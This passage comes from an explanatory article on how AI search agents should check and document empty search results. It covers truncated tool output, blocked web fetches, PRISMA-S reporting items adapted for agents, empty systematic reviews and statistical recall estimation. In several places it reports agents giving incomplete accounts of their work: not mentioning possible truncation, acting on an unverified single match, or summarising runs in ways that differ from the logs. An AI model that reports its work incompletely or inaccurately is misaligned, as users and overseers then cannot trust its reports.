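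The agent had two problems with ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that would be an obvious source for the drug question. When the researchers asked for studies with "FDAAA 801 Violations", meaning breaches of a US reporting law, the agent searched for the whole phrase and found nothing, because the correct search term was "FDAAA 801". For some trials, the website shows "No Results Posted", but the wrapper returned only a success status and an empty field, so the agent could not tell whether the trial had no posted results or the retrieval had failed. The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might have been truncated.

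### Truncated lists and skipped files

Tools shorten their output because a model can take in only so much text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints a coding agent's instructions, which state two such limits. File search stops at 50 matches, and if a command produces more than 30,000 characters, the agent sees only the first and last 10,000 and misses any match in the middle. Another file-search tool's description left out its limit of 100 matches, which *AT-AT* (2026) added using a method for improving tool descriptions from agents' traces.

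Agents don't always request the rest of a truncated output. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to seven online services, and found that no agent requested the second part of a response that was too long. The finding did not hold in logs from two other teams. The wording of the truncation notice may matter. In *TurnCost* (2026), agents narrowed their query in 76.9% of cases when the notice included advice on how to recover, compared with 44.0% when it didn't. A narrower query produces shorter output, but it may exclude the item the agent is looking for. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by saving the complete output to a file and showing the model the beginning, the end, the full size and the file's location. The agent still has to open the file, which the agent in the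 chat workspace did not do.

Some lookups return only the first match. If two customers share a name and a support agent's lookup returns the wrong one, the agent will find no trace of the order and may tell the customer that it doesn't exist. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents built on 36 models act on such records, with requests like cancelling a flight reservation. Agents carried out the request in 80% of runs when one record matched, and in 79% when two matched but the lookup showed only one. The rate fell to 54% when the lookup also gave the number of matches, and to 20% when it listed both records.

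The newest Claude and GPT models in the study always looked up the second record when the tool gave a count, and never acted on the wrong assumption that there was only one. When there was no sign of a second record, they acted on that assumption in at least 93% of runs. Better models therefore don't solve the problem when a tool's output omits its limits. About two in five of the capped tools that Zhao and colleagues sampled from agent toolkits and servers gave no sign that more records existed.

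File searches can also have hidden limits. By default, ripgrep, a common program for searching folders, skips hidden files, binary files and anything on a project's ignore list, and it does not follow links to other folders. An agent that uses it and reports "I searched the directory" may have searched only part of it. Indexes can leave out whole types of content, such as replies in chat threads, and some systems report an item as missing when the user lacks permission to see it.

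### Web pages that agents cannot read

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026 and could read this file on 6,368 of them. Of those sites, 14.3% to 17.8% blocked any given program that collects training data, and 6.7% to 9.8% blocked any given program that searches or fetches pages for a user. News publishers block more often. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* surveyed about 500 publishers and found that 20.0% blocked OpenAI's search crawler and 18.3% blocked the program that fetches pages for Claude users.

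AnswerIndex first published much higher figures because 715 sites refused requests for their robots.txt files and it counted them as blocking every crawler. Under the web standard for these files, a refusal means that no restrictions apply. Correcting the error lowered the share of sites blocking OpenAI's training crawler from 25.2% to 16.8%. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it treats a failed request as information about what the site contains.

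These figures describe what sites ask for, and not every agent complies. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites and watched how commercial AI services fetched pages from them. Anthropic's program checked robots.txt, while OpenAI's and xAI's did not.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used a simple program that respected robots.txt to request 7,293 pages in October 2026. About two thirds of the pages were sources cited in a question-answering dataset. Sites refused 21.5% of the requests. They returned a success code for 60.2%, but about a fifth of those responses lacked the page's main content. Some were tests meant to block bots, and others were empty frames that fill with text only in a full browser. So the program got the main content of fewer than half the pages. This result depends heavily on the mix of pages, and Zhang's closer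 review of a sample suggests that the automatic labels somewhat overstated the share without content. Among the cited sources, Springer, BioMed Central, MDPI and Scribd accounted for 67% of the bot tests and block pages that arrived with a success code, which matters for literature searches. A paywall can cause the same problem if it lets the agent read an abstract but not the paper.

Even a page that loads properly may be out of date or incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse stored copies, so an answer can reflect the old version of a page for 30 minutes to a day or more after the page changes. Services also store failures to load a page, which can keep the page out of answers after its owner has fixed it. None of the services read text that appears only when a page runs JavaScript, and xAI read only the first 0.5 MB of a page without telling the user.

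### Four checks before reporting an empty result

1. Run a positive control through the same filters. In the drug example, the agent could take a known randomised trial of another drug for the same condition, and repeat the search with only the drug's name changed. The database, date range and study type stay the same. The agent should decide in advance which record has to come back. If no known record satisfies every filter, it can test the filters separately. If the control fails, the agent has a fault to repair and cannot yet report an empty result.

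2. Compare the filtered and unfiltered counts. If removing a filter leaves a large count unchanged, the tool has probably ignored the filter. With small counts the comparison proves little, since every record may happen to satisfy the filter. If adding the filter takes the count to zero, the agent should open some of the excluded records and check whether they really fail the condition. A date filter that removes a record from the wrong day is working correctly. The agent must also not report unfiltered results as though the filter had applied. One model in Li and colleagues' experiment dropped the department filter and received 42,619,384 records, which said nothing about the department it wanted.

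3. Open all truncated output. The agent should follow every notice such as "showing 50 of 1,244", request the remaining pages and read any overflow file. If it can't get the rest, the result is incomplete, because nobody knows whether the missing part contains a match.

4. Log every failed fetch, including pages that loaded without their content. Zhang found that three cheap signs, used together, caught 86% of unusable responses while wrongly flagging about 5% of good ones. The signs are very little text, a redirect to the site's homepage, and a close resemblance to what the site returns for a made-up address. The agent can retry such pages in a full browser. That took about twelve times as long in Zhang's test, and 43.5% of the pages that had refused the simple program returned a success code to the browser. The log should also record the length of each output. The researchers behind *Harness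 or Model?* (2026) could not establish whether a truncation limit had ever taken effect, because their traces kept only 2,000-character previews.

### What a passed control does not prove

A positive control can show that the database responded and that the filters let a suitable record through, but not that the database covers the whole question. For example, finding a trial from 2015 is no evidence that the database includes regional congresses from the 1980s, and a match in an ordinary file is no evidence about the hidden files that the search skipped.

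A control search also doesn't test whether the query's wording would match the unknown item. Petrova and colleagues simulated an agent's keyword search on 500 real bug reports for which they knew which file needed changing. The search missed that file in 221 cases (44.2%). In one case, the path of the missed file, global_settings.py, shared no terms with the report. A control using any other file could have passed, because the search tool was working as designed.

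When an agent tests its search with a known trial, it is likely to choose a famous one because the agent already knows about it. A famous trial with a standard title and full indexing is easy to find, but the same database might not return an obscure trial listed under an old drug name. Finding one easy item shows that the search can find something, but estimating recall takes a larger and more representative set of known items.

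## Recording what was searched and how

Once an agent has checked that its search worked, it has to leave a record that someone else can inspect. The most detailed rules for such records come from medicine, where doctors and health services rely on searches they did not run. Most of these rules also suit agents, but the rules don't require searchers to report recall or facts that matter only when software runs the search, such as which model wrote the queries.

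### Systematic reviews and their searches

A systematic review answers a question by gathering every study that meets stated criteria and summarising their combined findings. A team reviewing the drug from the earlier example would decide which trials count, search several databases, screen the records and combine the results of the trials that qualify. Screening and combining can't recover a trial that the search missed.

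Readers need enough detail to repeat the search, so they can look for errors, judge whether a review's authors overlooked or avoided inconvenient studies, and add newer studies. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) warns that readers may suspect bias if they cannot tell how a review's authors gathered their studies.

PRISMA-S is a checklist for reporting literature searches. It extends PRISMA, the most commonly used reporting guideline for systematic reviews. Its developers started with 405 possible items from 61 sources and reduced them to 16 through three rounds of expert surveys, a conference and a public consultation. PRISMA-S requires a full search strategy for every source. The 2009 version of PRISMA required one for only one database, so a review that searched six could omit the strategies for the other five.

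The checklist covers only how authors report a search, so a team could complete all 16 items for a search that misspelled the drug's name. But the misspelling would then be in the published record, where a reader could find it.

### The 16 items and their equivalents for an agent

PRISMA-S predates current search agents, so the last column of the table is an adaptation. In PRISMA-S, a "limit" means a restriction built into the database, such as a date range, and a "search filter" means a ready-made block of search terms, such as one that picks out randomised trials.

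| Item | What a human reviewer should report | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Database name | Each database, and the platform used to search it | Each source, and the tool or API that reached it |
| 2. Multi-database searching | The platform and every database searched together on it | Every index behind a tool that searches several at once, or a note that the tool does not disclose them |
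| 3. Study registries | Each registry searched | The same, with any registry the agent tried but could not read |
| 4. Online resources and browsing | Websites, conference proceedings and other sources browsed, and how | Sites visited, the search engine, and how many results the agent read |
| 5. Citation searching | Whether the reviewer followed references or later citations, and how | The same, with the papers the agent started from |
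| 6. Contacts | Whether the reviewer asked authors, experts or manufacturers | Whether the agent asked the user or anyone else |
| 7. Other methods | Any other source or method, such as personal files | Facts from the model's memory, the user's files or earlier sessions |
| 8. Full search strategies | Every strategy, copied and pasted exactly as run | Every query and its parameters, exported from the log |
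| 9. Limits and restrictions | All limits with reasons, or a statement that there were none | The same, including default settings and caps on results |
| 10. Search filters | Any published filter, with a citation and any changes | The same, plus any query template supplied by the developer |
| 11. Prior work | Earlier reviews whose strategies the reviewer reused | Queries reused from a published review or an earlier run |
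| 12. Updates | How the reviewer updated the search | Whether the agent repeated any queries later, and what it changed |
| 13. Dates of searches | The date of the last search, for each strategy | The date and time of each query |
| 14. Peer review | Whether anyone reviewed the search strategy | Whether a person or another model checked the queries |
| 15. Total records | The number of records from each source | The number of records from each query and source |
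| 16. Deduplication | How the reviewer removed duplicates, and with what software | How the agent recognised duplicates, and how many it removed |

Some of these details seem minor but matter when a search finds nothing. *PRISMA-S* asks for the platform as well as the database because at least ten platforms offer MEDLINE, a large database of medical articles. These platforms interpret queries differently, and some search the full text while others search only the abstract and keywords. If an agent reports only "I searched MEDLINE", readers can't tell which platform it used, and so can't tell how its query was interpreted or what text was searched.

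A search limit can exclude the study someone is looking for. Limiting a search to randomised trials returns only articles an indexer has labelled as randomised trials, and indexing can take six months or more. If the agent in the drug example had used this limit, it could have missed a trial published a few weeks earlier.

For web searches, the number of results read matters as much as the query. *PRISMA-S* gives the example of a review whose authors searched Google and screened the first 20 results. An agent may look at only ten, but "I searched the web" would describe both searches equally well.

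Item 7 covers sources that nobody else can search, such as a reviewer's own files. An agent's closest equivalent is the information its model retains from training. If the agent skipped a journal because that information suggested the journal publishes only on surgery, the record should include that reason, because a specialist might know that it is wrong.

### The missing item on recall

None of the 16 items in *PRISMA-S* calls for an estimate of the search's recall. The guideline defines recall in its glossary, under the name "sensitivity", and mentions it when explaining why reviewers should prefer search filters to database limits. Developers have tested many published filters, and a reviewer who cites one of these also points readers to a measurement of its recall. But that measurement applies only to the filter, which is one part of the query. If a filter picks up 98% of randomised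 trials and the terms for the drug pick up half of the relevant records, the whole search finds at most half of them.

In *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, Lagisz and colleagues found that reviewers almost never report an evaluation of their search terms, and recommend that reviewers do so.

Leaving out estimated recall does less harm in a review that includes 30 studies, because readers who know the field can spot a problem when a study they expected is missing. An empty result gives them no list to check. An agent that completed all 16 items would tell the reader where and how it looked, but not how likely it was to find the trial, so estimated recall should be a seventeenth item for empty results.

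### How well published reviews comply

Human authors often leave out details that PRISMA-S requires. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2023) checked six PRISMA-S items for each of the 453 database searches in a random sample of 100 reviews that MEDLINE had indexed in November 2021.

| Item | Searches that met it |
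|---|---|
| Database and platform | 47.2% |
| Multi-database searching, including searches to which it did not apply | 81.2% |
| Full search strategy | 29.4% |
| Limits and restrictions | 22.1% |
| Exact date | 22.7% |
| Number of records | 49.9% |
| All six | 4.9% |

The 81.2% for multi-database searching overstates how often authors reported it, because the researchers also counted searches to which the item did not apply. The item did not apply in 41 of the 45 reviews counted as meeting it throughout.

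All but one of the reviews came out in 2021, the same year as PRISMA-S, so many of the authors had probably finished their searches before they could have read it. The figures are therefore better evidence of what authors omit without the checklist than of how well they follow it.

Rethlefsen and colleagues also reran the searches where they could. For 47 of the 453 searches (10.4%), the new number of records was within 10% of the original. Most of the others could not be compared because the authors had not given enough information to run the search or had not reported a number to compare with. Of the 88 searches that could be compared, 53% came within 10%, but six differed by more than 1,000%. Only one of the 100 reviews came within 10% for every database it had searched.

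Other studies find better reporting, partly because they apply looser tests. *The case of the disappearing librarians* applied a basic check to 209 reviews and found that 78% had a reproducible search strategy. 9% had no strategy at all, although all 209 included the standard diagram of how many records remained at each stage. *Effect of librarian collaboration on otolaryngology systematic review and meta-analysis quality* looked at reviews on ear, nose and throat medicine. In 2021, 82.5% of these used a reporting tool such as PRISMA, but 36.8% gave no reproducible strategy and 52.0% gave no exact search date. An agent given a checklist may likewise fail to report everything on it.

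Even careful authors can leave readers unsure whether they took a search step if they don't mention it. *Reliability and reproducibility of systematic reviews informing the 2020–2025 Dietary Guidelines* assessed eight reviews, each by a team that included two information specialists. All eight satisfied ten of the PRISMA-S items and failed five, including the items on browsing and on reusing earlier strategies. The assessors could not tell whether the teams had skipped those steps or had taken them without reporting it. An agent can avoid this ambiguity by writing "none" for each step it did not take.

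Agents also have an advantage over human reviewers, because the software around the model can log every call as it happens. The list of queries should come from that log rather than from the model's account of the run, since the two may not match.

### Reviews that find no eligible study

Reviewers use the term "empty review" for a systematic review that found no study meeting its criteria, even if the search returned thousands of records. An empty review is a human counterpart of an agent's empty result.

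Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health evidence, publishes many empty reviews. *Empty Reviews* (Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues, 2012) found that 376 of Cochrane's 4,320 reviews (8.7%) were empty in August 2010. *Empty review evaluation* (Jones, 2022) counted 495 among 6,488 new and updated reviews (7.6%) over the following eleven years. The rate varies widely by subject. In 2010, more than a quarter of the reviews from Cochrane's group on cystic fibrosis and genetic disorders were empty, while eight of its 53 groups had none.

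Empty reviews seem to be rarer elsewhere. *Nature and reporting characteristics of UK health technology assessment systematic reviews* found that only 1% of reviews in a 2014 sample were empty, excluding those from Cochrane and British health technology assessments. One possible reason is that teams who find nothing are less likely to publish.

Yaffe and colleagues suggest that a review may be empty because the field is new, the question is very specific or the criteria are too strict. If the criteria are too strict, the reviewers may have rejected plenty of research. The empty reviews Yaffe and colleagues examined listed 9.6 excluded studies on average, and one listed 124. But a quarter listed none, and Jones found that a fifth of the later empty reviews had no such list in the usual place. Without the list, a reader cannot tell whether nobody has studied the treatment or the reviewers rejected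 many studies of it.

Reviewers have disagreed about how to use those excluded studies. Yaffe and colleagues trace the dispute to 2007, when Lang and colleagues proposed that empty reviews should include observations from the excluded studies. Green and colleagues replied that conclusions based on studies that don't meet a review's criteria are more likely to be biased and could mislead readers.

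As a compromise, Cochrane EPOC's *Reporting empty reviews and results from excluded studies* (2017) allows authors who expect to find little to add a second objective to their plan, such as describing what people have tried, with its own criteria for which studies count. They report these findings under a separate heading in the results. If they merely came across interesting ineligible studies, they can mention them cautiously in the discussion, but should make clear that they did not search for such studies systematically.

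Jones notes that, under Cochrane's standards, authors' conclusions should not make recommendations for practice, but should give constructive guidance on the research still needed. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, adds advice for all reviews that is particularly useful for empty ones. Authors should list the excluded studies that readers are most likely to think eligible, with a reason for each, and any relevant studies still in progress. They should also consider what could have made them miss studies, instead of emphasising how comprehensive the search was.

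An agent can follow the same advice by reporting its near misses. In the drug example, these might be a study with no comparison group, a randomised trial in a related condition, and a registered trial that is still recruiting patients. The reader may decide that the recruiting trial answers the question. The agent should not conclude that the drug doesn't work, or that doctors should avoid it, because finding no trial is not evidence about the drug's effects.

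### Patent searches and requests for government records

Fields outside medicine also have rules for reporting a search that may find nothing. Patent examiners, for example, look for earlier publications that would show an invention is not new. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries with one application, the examiner writes an international search report. The report lists the classification fields and databases searched and, where practicable, the search terms.

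The classification fields are a useful addition to PRISMA-S. Patent offices sort documents into detailed technical classes by what the documents describe, whatever words the inventors used. A list of the classes searched shows which areas of technology the examiner covered, and an engineer might notice that a neighbouring class is missing. Medical databases have a rough equivalent in their subject headings, so the agent in the drug example could report which headings it searched as well as which words. The examiner's report also has a field for any claims (the statements that define the invention) that were not searched, and the reasons. An agent could also list the parts of the question it left out, such as trials in children. The patent rule is weaker than PRISMA-S on search terms, though, because PRISMA-S requires the full strategy in every case.

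The second rule comes from American courts. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and can sue if they doubt a "no records" answer. In *Oglesby v. Department of the Army* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the agency must then describe its search in reasonable detail, including the search terms and the type of search, and state that it searched all files likely to contain the records. The State Department, one of the agencies in the case, had reported searching only the record system "most likely" to contain what the writer Carl Oglesby wanted. The court ruled that an agency cannot search only one system if others are also likely to have the information.

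In *Valencia-Lucena v. Coast Guard* (1999), the same court added that agencies must follow up clear leads to other places where the records might be. In *Iturralde v. Comptroller of the Currency* (2003), it held that the adequacy of a search depends on its methods, not its results, so one missing document does not by itself prove a search inadequate.

PRISMA-S requires a list of the sources searched, but authors don't have to account for likely sources they left out. The court's rule covers that gap. If the drug was first used in Japan, a Japanese trial registry is an obvious source, and an agent that didn't search it should say so and explain why. The duty to follow leads also suits agents. If a paper mentions "an earlier controlled trial" without a reference, the agent should try to identify that trial before it reports an empty result.

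Neither rule has a recall requirement. The courts require a reasonable search, but a reasonable search of badly organised files may still miss half of the relevant material.

### What an agent must add

PRISMA-S assumes that a person wrote the queries, looked at the results and decided when to stop. When an agent does this work, the search record needs seven more details.

1. The model and its version, along with the instructions it received. As the experiment by Liu, Zhu and colleagues showed, recall can vary widely between agents even when the tool and the collection stay the same.

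2. The tool and the date of its index. The date of a query shows when the agent asked, but the tool may have answered from a copy of the collection made weeks earlier. If the agent can't find out the date of the index, it should record it as unknown.

3. The queries exactly as sent, with every parameter. A summary can conceal a mistake such as the misplaced hyphen in the company size filter described earlier. The log should also keep the request as it left the agent's software, because a wrapper can change what the model wrote.

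4. The number of pages returned and the number opened. "Screened 420 records" could mean that the agent read 420 abstracts, or that it glanced at 420 titles and opened six papers. If the tool reports how many records matched in total, that number belongs in the log too.

5. Failed fetches, including pages that loaded without their main content. For each one, the agent should give the address, what went wrong and whether it tried again. Ten failures on unrelated news sites may not matter, while one failure on the main trial registry could undermine the whole result.

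6. Work passed to subagents. Some agents divide a search among subagents, which are further runs of a model that each do part of the job and return a summary. If a subagent reports that it found nothing, the main agent has received an empty result that it did not witness. The record should contain each subagent's instructions and its own log. Otherwise, a subagent that was asked only for trials since 2000 could shrink the search scope without the reader knowing.

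7. The reason for stopping, which may be budget, time or judgement. If the agent ran out of money, time or room for text, it should list the searches it had planned but not made. If it decided that it had done enough, it should explain why, for example because its last five queries had returned only records it had already seen. PRISMA-S has a precedent for this, since it asks reviewers who read only a fixed number of web results to report the cut-off and the rationale for it.

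Few readers will want the full search record in the answer itself. PRISMA-S deals with the same problem by putting the main databases and the date of the last search in the abstract and the full strategies in a supplement. It also recommends a permanent online archive, because supplements on journal websites can disappear. Companies that run agents should similarly keep each log for as long as people rely on the answer. But some logs can't be public. A support agent's log may contain other customers' details, so the company might have to restrict it to auditors and give the customer a summary.

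### Guidance on using AI in evidence synthesis

Organisations that produce systematic reviews have begun to set rules for AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence on using AI in systematic reviews and similar work. It requires human oversight, and full and transparent reporting of any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". Cochrane adds in its announcement that reviewers remain responsible for their work and must ensure that AI does not compromise its rigour.

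This rule clearly applies when a search agent decides which of 420 records are relevant. It applies less obviously when the agent writes queries or chooses when to stop, but both involve judgements that can cause it to miss a study, so reviewers should report them too.

The statement supports the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. According to slides published by the US National Academies, RAISE's developers released a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in the summer of 2025. They have since updated it twice and submitted it to a journal. The recommendations also apply to companies that make AI tools, which should publish enough information for reviewers to decide whether a tool is suitable. This matters for agents because the tool's developer may be the only one who knows what its index covers. RAISE may also influence American standards.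 Its developers presented it in April 2026 at the National Academies' webinar *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), part of a series on updating the standards for systematic reviews.

In their July 2026 chapter, Cumpston and colleagues list five details that Cochrane authors must disclose: the tool, its version, the dates of use, the purpose and the justification. An author could provide all five without giving a single query, for example by writing "We used this agent, in this version, on 3 November to look for trials, because it saved time." PRISMA-S would still require the queries, but neither list covers failed fetches, the work of subagents or the reason an agent stopped.

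PRISMA-trAIce, a checklist proposed in 2025, is for reviews in which AI did some of the work, so it is more relevant here than the similarly named PRISMA-AI. PRISMA-AI is for reviews of research about AI in health care, whether or not the reviewers used AI.

### When a second run gives different queries

A sceptic might object that record-keeping serves little purpose because nobody can reproduce an agent's search. If someone asks the same agent the same question tomorrow, it will probably write different queries, and the web will have changed.

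Human searches are less reproducible than this objection implies. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, chose ten reviews with unusually complete reporting from a set of 300. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years of experience, independently reran the database searches from the published strategies. For 43 searches, they could compare their number of records with the original. One specialist's number differed by more than 10% in 58% of cases and the other's in 49%. The two specialists also differed from each other by more than 10% in 31% of searches. Hamilton and colleagues attribute most of the differences from the original searches to syntax errors, undisclosed settings and variations between platforms.

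Hamilton and colleagues also found that repeating the later steps of the reviews seldom changed the results meaningfully. But the researchers who repeated those steps used the studies that the original authors had found, so a study that only the new searches could have found had no way to affect the results. The finding therefore does not show that the differences between searches were harmless.

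Another problem with the objection is that rerunning an agent's queries is different from rerunning the agent. If the log contains the exact queries, anyone with access to the same tools can send them again without a model. The results may differ because the collection has changed, but the reader can then ask what changed.

People can inspect the record of a search even when nobody can repeat the search itself. A specialist might spot missing names, a librarian might notice a date limit that nobody asked for, and a programmer might find that one database returned an error each time.

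*PRISMA-S* also requires human reviewers to report, in as much detail as they can, search methods that others can't repeat. For example, some databases have a "related articles" feature that relies on a secret formula, and no reader can search a reviewer's personal files or repeat a conversation with an expert.

A log shows only the queries that the agent sent, and a reader may not think of the one that would have worked. A second run may happen to try it. If that run finds a trial, the first run missed it, so comparing runs can reveal something about recall that the log of a single run can't.

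## Estimating recall when nothing was found

Comparing two runs is one of several ways to estimate recall. Most of the others come from document review, in which lawyers or researchers search thousands of documents for the relevant few. All of these methods need some relevant documents to infer how many the search missed. An agent with an empty result has none, so it has to measure its recall on something else.

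### How reviewers normally estimate recall

The most direct method uses a random sample of the whole collection. Reviewers read every document in the sample, count the relevant ones, $Y$, and count how many of those the search had also found, $X$. The estimate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{X}{Y}.$$

Estimating recall takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) says that a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers have to read about 38,500 randomly chosen documents to find that many.

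Small samples take less work to review but give imprecise estimates. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of reviewers who find 5 relevant studies in a random sample of 100 and infer that a collection of 10,000 contains about 500. The exact 95% interval for that total runs from about 160 to 1,130. Reviewers who stop once they have found the estimated number can therefore stop much too early or much too late. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how often this happens with a sample of 1,000 from 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. Reviewers aiming for 95% recall would stop too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, they would overestimate the total so much that they read the entire collection.

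A second method samples only the documents that nobody has read. Elusion is the share of these that are relevant. If reviewers have found $F$ relevant documents and $U$ documents remain unread, with elusion $e$, then

$$\hat{r} = \frac{F}{F + eU}.$$

Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. If 6,000 documents remain unread and 1% of them are relevant, the search has missed 60. Its recall is 76% if it found 190 relevant documents, but only 25% if it found 20. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen make this objection to the rule of thumb that reviewers can stop after a long run of irrelevant documents.

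Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two searches. Let the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ relevant items, with $m$ in common. If the second search is no more likely to find an item because the first one did, then $m/n_2$ estimates the recall of the first search, and the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If the searches find 20 and 15 items and share 12, the first search has an estimated recall of 80% and the total is 25. Together they found 23 of the 25. The Chapman correction reduces the bias in small samples by adding one to each count:

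$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1.$$

Statistical stopping rules tell reviewers when they have read enough to claim a certain recall. In the rule that Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, propose, a separate team first finds a random sample of $s$ relevant documents. The main reviewers stop when they reach the $j$-th of these in the course of their own work. For a target recall $t$ and 95% confidence, $j$ is the smallest number for which

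$$\sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \binom{s}{k} t^k (1-t)^{s-k} \ge 0.95.$$

To claim a recall of at least 80%, the reviewers must reach all 14 documents in a sample of 14, or 28 in a sample of 30. They have to fix these numbers in advance. If they recalculate $X/Y$ after each batch and stop when it first reaches the target, they can stop too early because of a lucky batch. With a sample of ten and a target of 50%, Lewis and colleagues' formula gives an average true recall of about 45%.

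Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule needs no sample at the start. Reviewers read the most promising documents first, find $F$ relevant ones, and then draw $n$ documents at random from the $N$ still unread. If $k$ of these are relevant, the smallest number of relevant documents among the $N$ that would put recall below the target is

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{F+k}{t} - F + 1 \right\rfloor.$$

The reviewers can stop when a sample would have less than a 5% chance of containing $k$ or fewer relevant documents if there were $K$ of them.

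*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reported in July 2025 that reviewers still had no consensus on a stopping rule and that most ready-made tools did not include one.

### Why these methods fail at zero

Suppose the databases in the drug example hold another 6,000 records about the condition, which the agent has not read. A random sample of the collection will almost certainly contain no trial of the drug. Both $X$ and $Y$ are then zero, and the estimate of recall is zero divided by zero.

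When two searches both find nothing, the capture-recapture estimate is also zero divided by zero. The Chapman correction avoids dividing by zero but gives $(1 \times 1)/1 - 1 = 0$, an estimate of zero trials regardless of how thorough the two searches were.

Elusion seems more useful because a sample with no relevant records still sets an upper limit. If the agent reads 300 of the 6,000 records at random and finds no trial, it can say with 95% confidence that elusion is at most

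$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

But 1% of 6,000 is 60 records, and the user wants to know whether there is even one. If the unread records contain exactly one trial, the sample had only a 5% chance of including it. The sample is effectively another search with a recall of 0.05, so finding nothing in it barely lowers the probability that the trial exists.

The stopping rules have a similar problem. The table shows the results of applying Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test to 1,000 unread records, with a target recall of 95% and a sample with no relevant records.

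| Relevant records found before sampling | Records the reviewers must draw before they can stop |
|---|---|
| 190 | About 240 |
| 19 | About 780 |
| 0 | More than 950 |

When $F$ and $k$ are both zero, $K$ is 1 whatever the target. The reviewers must then read more than 95% of the unread records, or over 5,700 in the drug example. They can't apply Lewis and colleagues' rule, because they have no relevant documents to put in the sample. Most search agents couldn't draw a random sample anyway, since their tools return the best matches for a query.

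### Testing the search on known items

The agent can estimate its recall by repeating a positive control on many items that resemble the one it is looking for. In the drug example, it could collect 20 randomised trials of related drugs from the reference lists of published reviews. It would then repeat its 14 queries for each trial, changing only the drug's name. If it retrieves 17 of the 20, its estimated recall is 0.85.

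With only 20 trials, chance has a large effect on the result. The exact 95% interval, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, has a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $H$. If recall were $L$, the agent would find 17 or more of the 20 only 2.5% of the time. If it were $H$, the agent would find 17 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=17}^{20} \binom{20}{k} L^k (1-L)^{20-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{17} \binom{20}{k} H^k (1-H)^{20-k} = 0.025.$$

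The interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. For a reader who started with a 30% probability that the trial exists, the remaining probability is 6% at the estimate and ranges from 1% to 14% across the interval. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of known trials.

| Known trials retrieved | Estimated recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
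| 17 of 20 | 85% | 62% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 76% to 91% |

A single successful control gives almost no information about recall. An agent that retrieves 17 of 20 controls still cannot claim a recall of at least 80% with 95% confidence. By Lewis and colleagues' formula, it would have to retrieve all 20.

The source of the known trials determines what the estimate covers. If the agent takes them from the databases it is searching, it measures only how well the queries work, and has to multiply the result by the databases' coverage. If it takes them from reference lists or a specialist, some may be missing from the databases, so the estimate already includes coverage. The test should include screening too. If the agent retrieved 17 of 20 known trials but dismissed one because of its title, its recall would be 16 of 20, or 80%.

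### Why the estimate is probably too high

Known trials are usually easier to find than unknown ones, because someone has already found them. Suppose that half of all trials are easy, with a 90% chance of retrieval, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The true recall is 65%. But if 18 of the 20 known trials are easy, the agent will retrieve 17 of them on average and estimate its recall at 85%. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't correct for this, because it allows only for chance. A larger set chosen in the same way would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too high.

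In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) compared Elicit, an AI tool for literature searches, with four published reviews. Elicit retrieved 11 eligible studies that the reviews had missed. Four were trials of fertility treatments that appeared in neither of the medical databases MEDLINE and Embase. If an agent had tested its search on known trials taken from the fertility review, the test would have included none of these four. Lau and Golder also put the reviews' own recall at 94.5%, but they counted only studies that Elicit or the reviewers found, so any eligible study that both missed would lower that figure.

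The language model may also write queries that suit well-known trials because those trials were in its training data. An agent can reduce this problem by finalizing its queries before it sees the list of known trials.

An agent should use some of the known trials to improve its queries and keep the rest for measuring recall. If it adds synonyms until it finds most of the known trials, the search may improve, but recall measured on those same trials will tend to be too high, as it would if reviewers stopped at the first favourable estimate.

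### Planted targets

Someone who controls the collection can plant an item and see whether the agent finds it. The API that Shoffner hid on his company's website was a planted target. To learn whether an agent would notice a certain kind of security flaw, a company can add several examples of it to a copy of its code.

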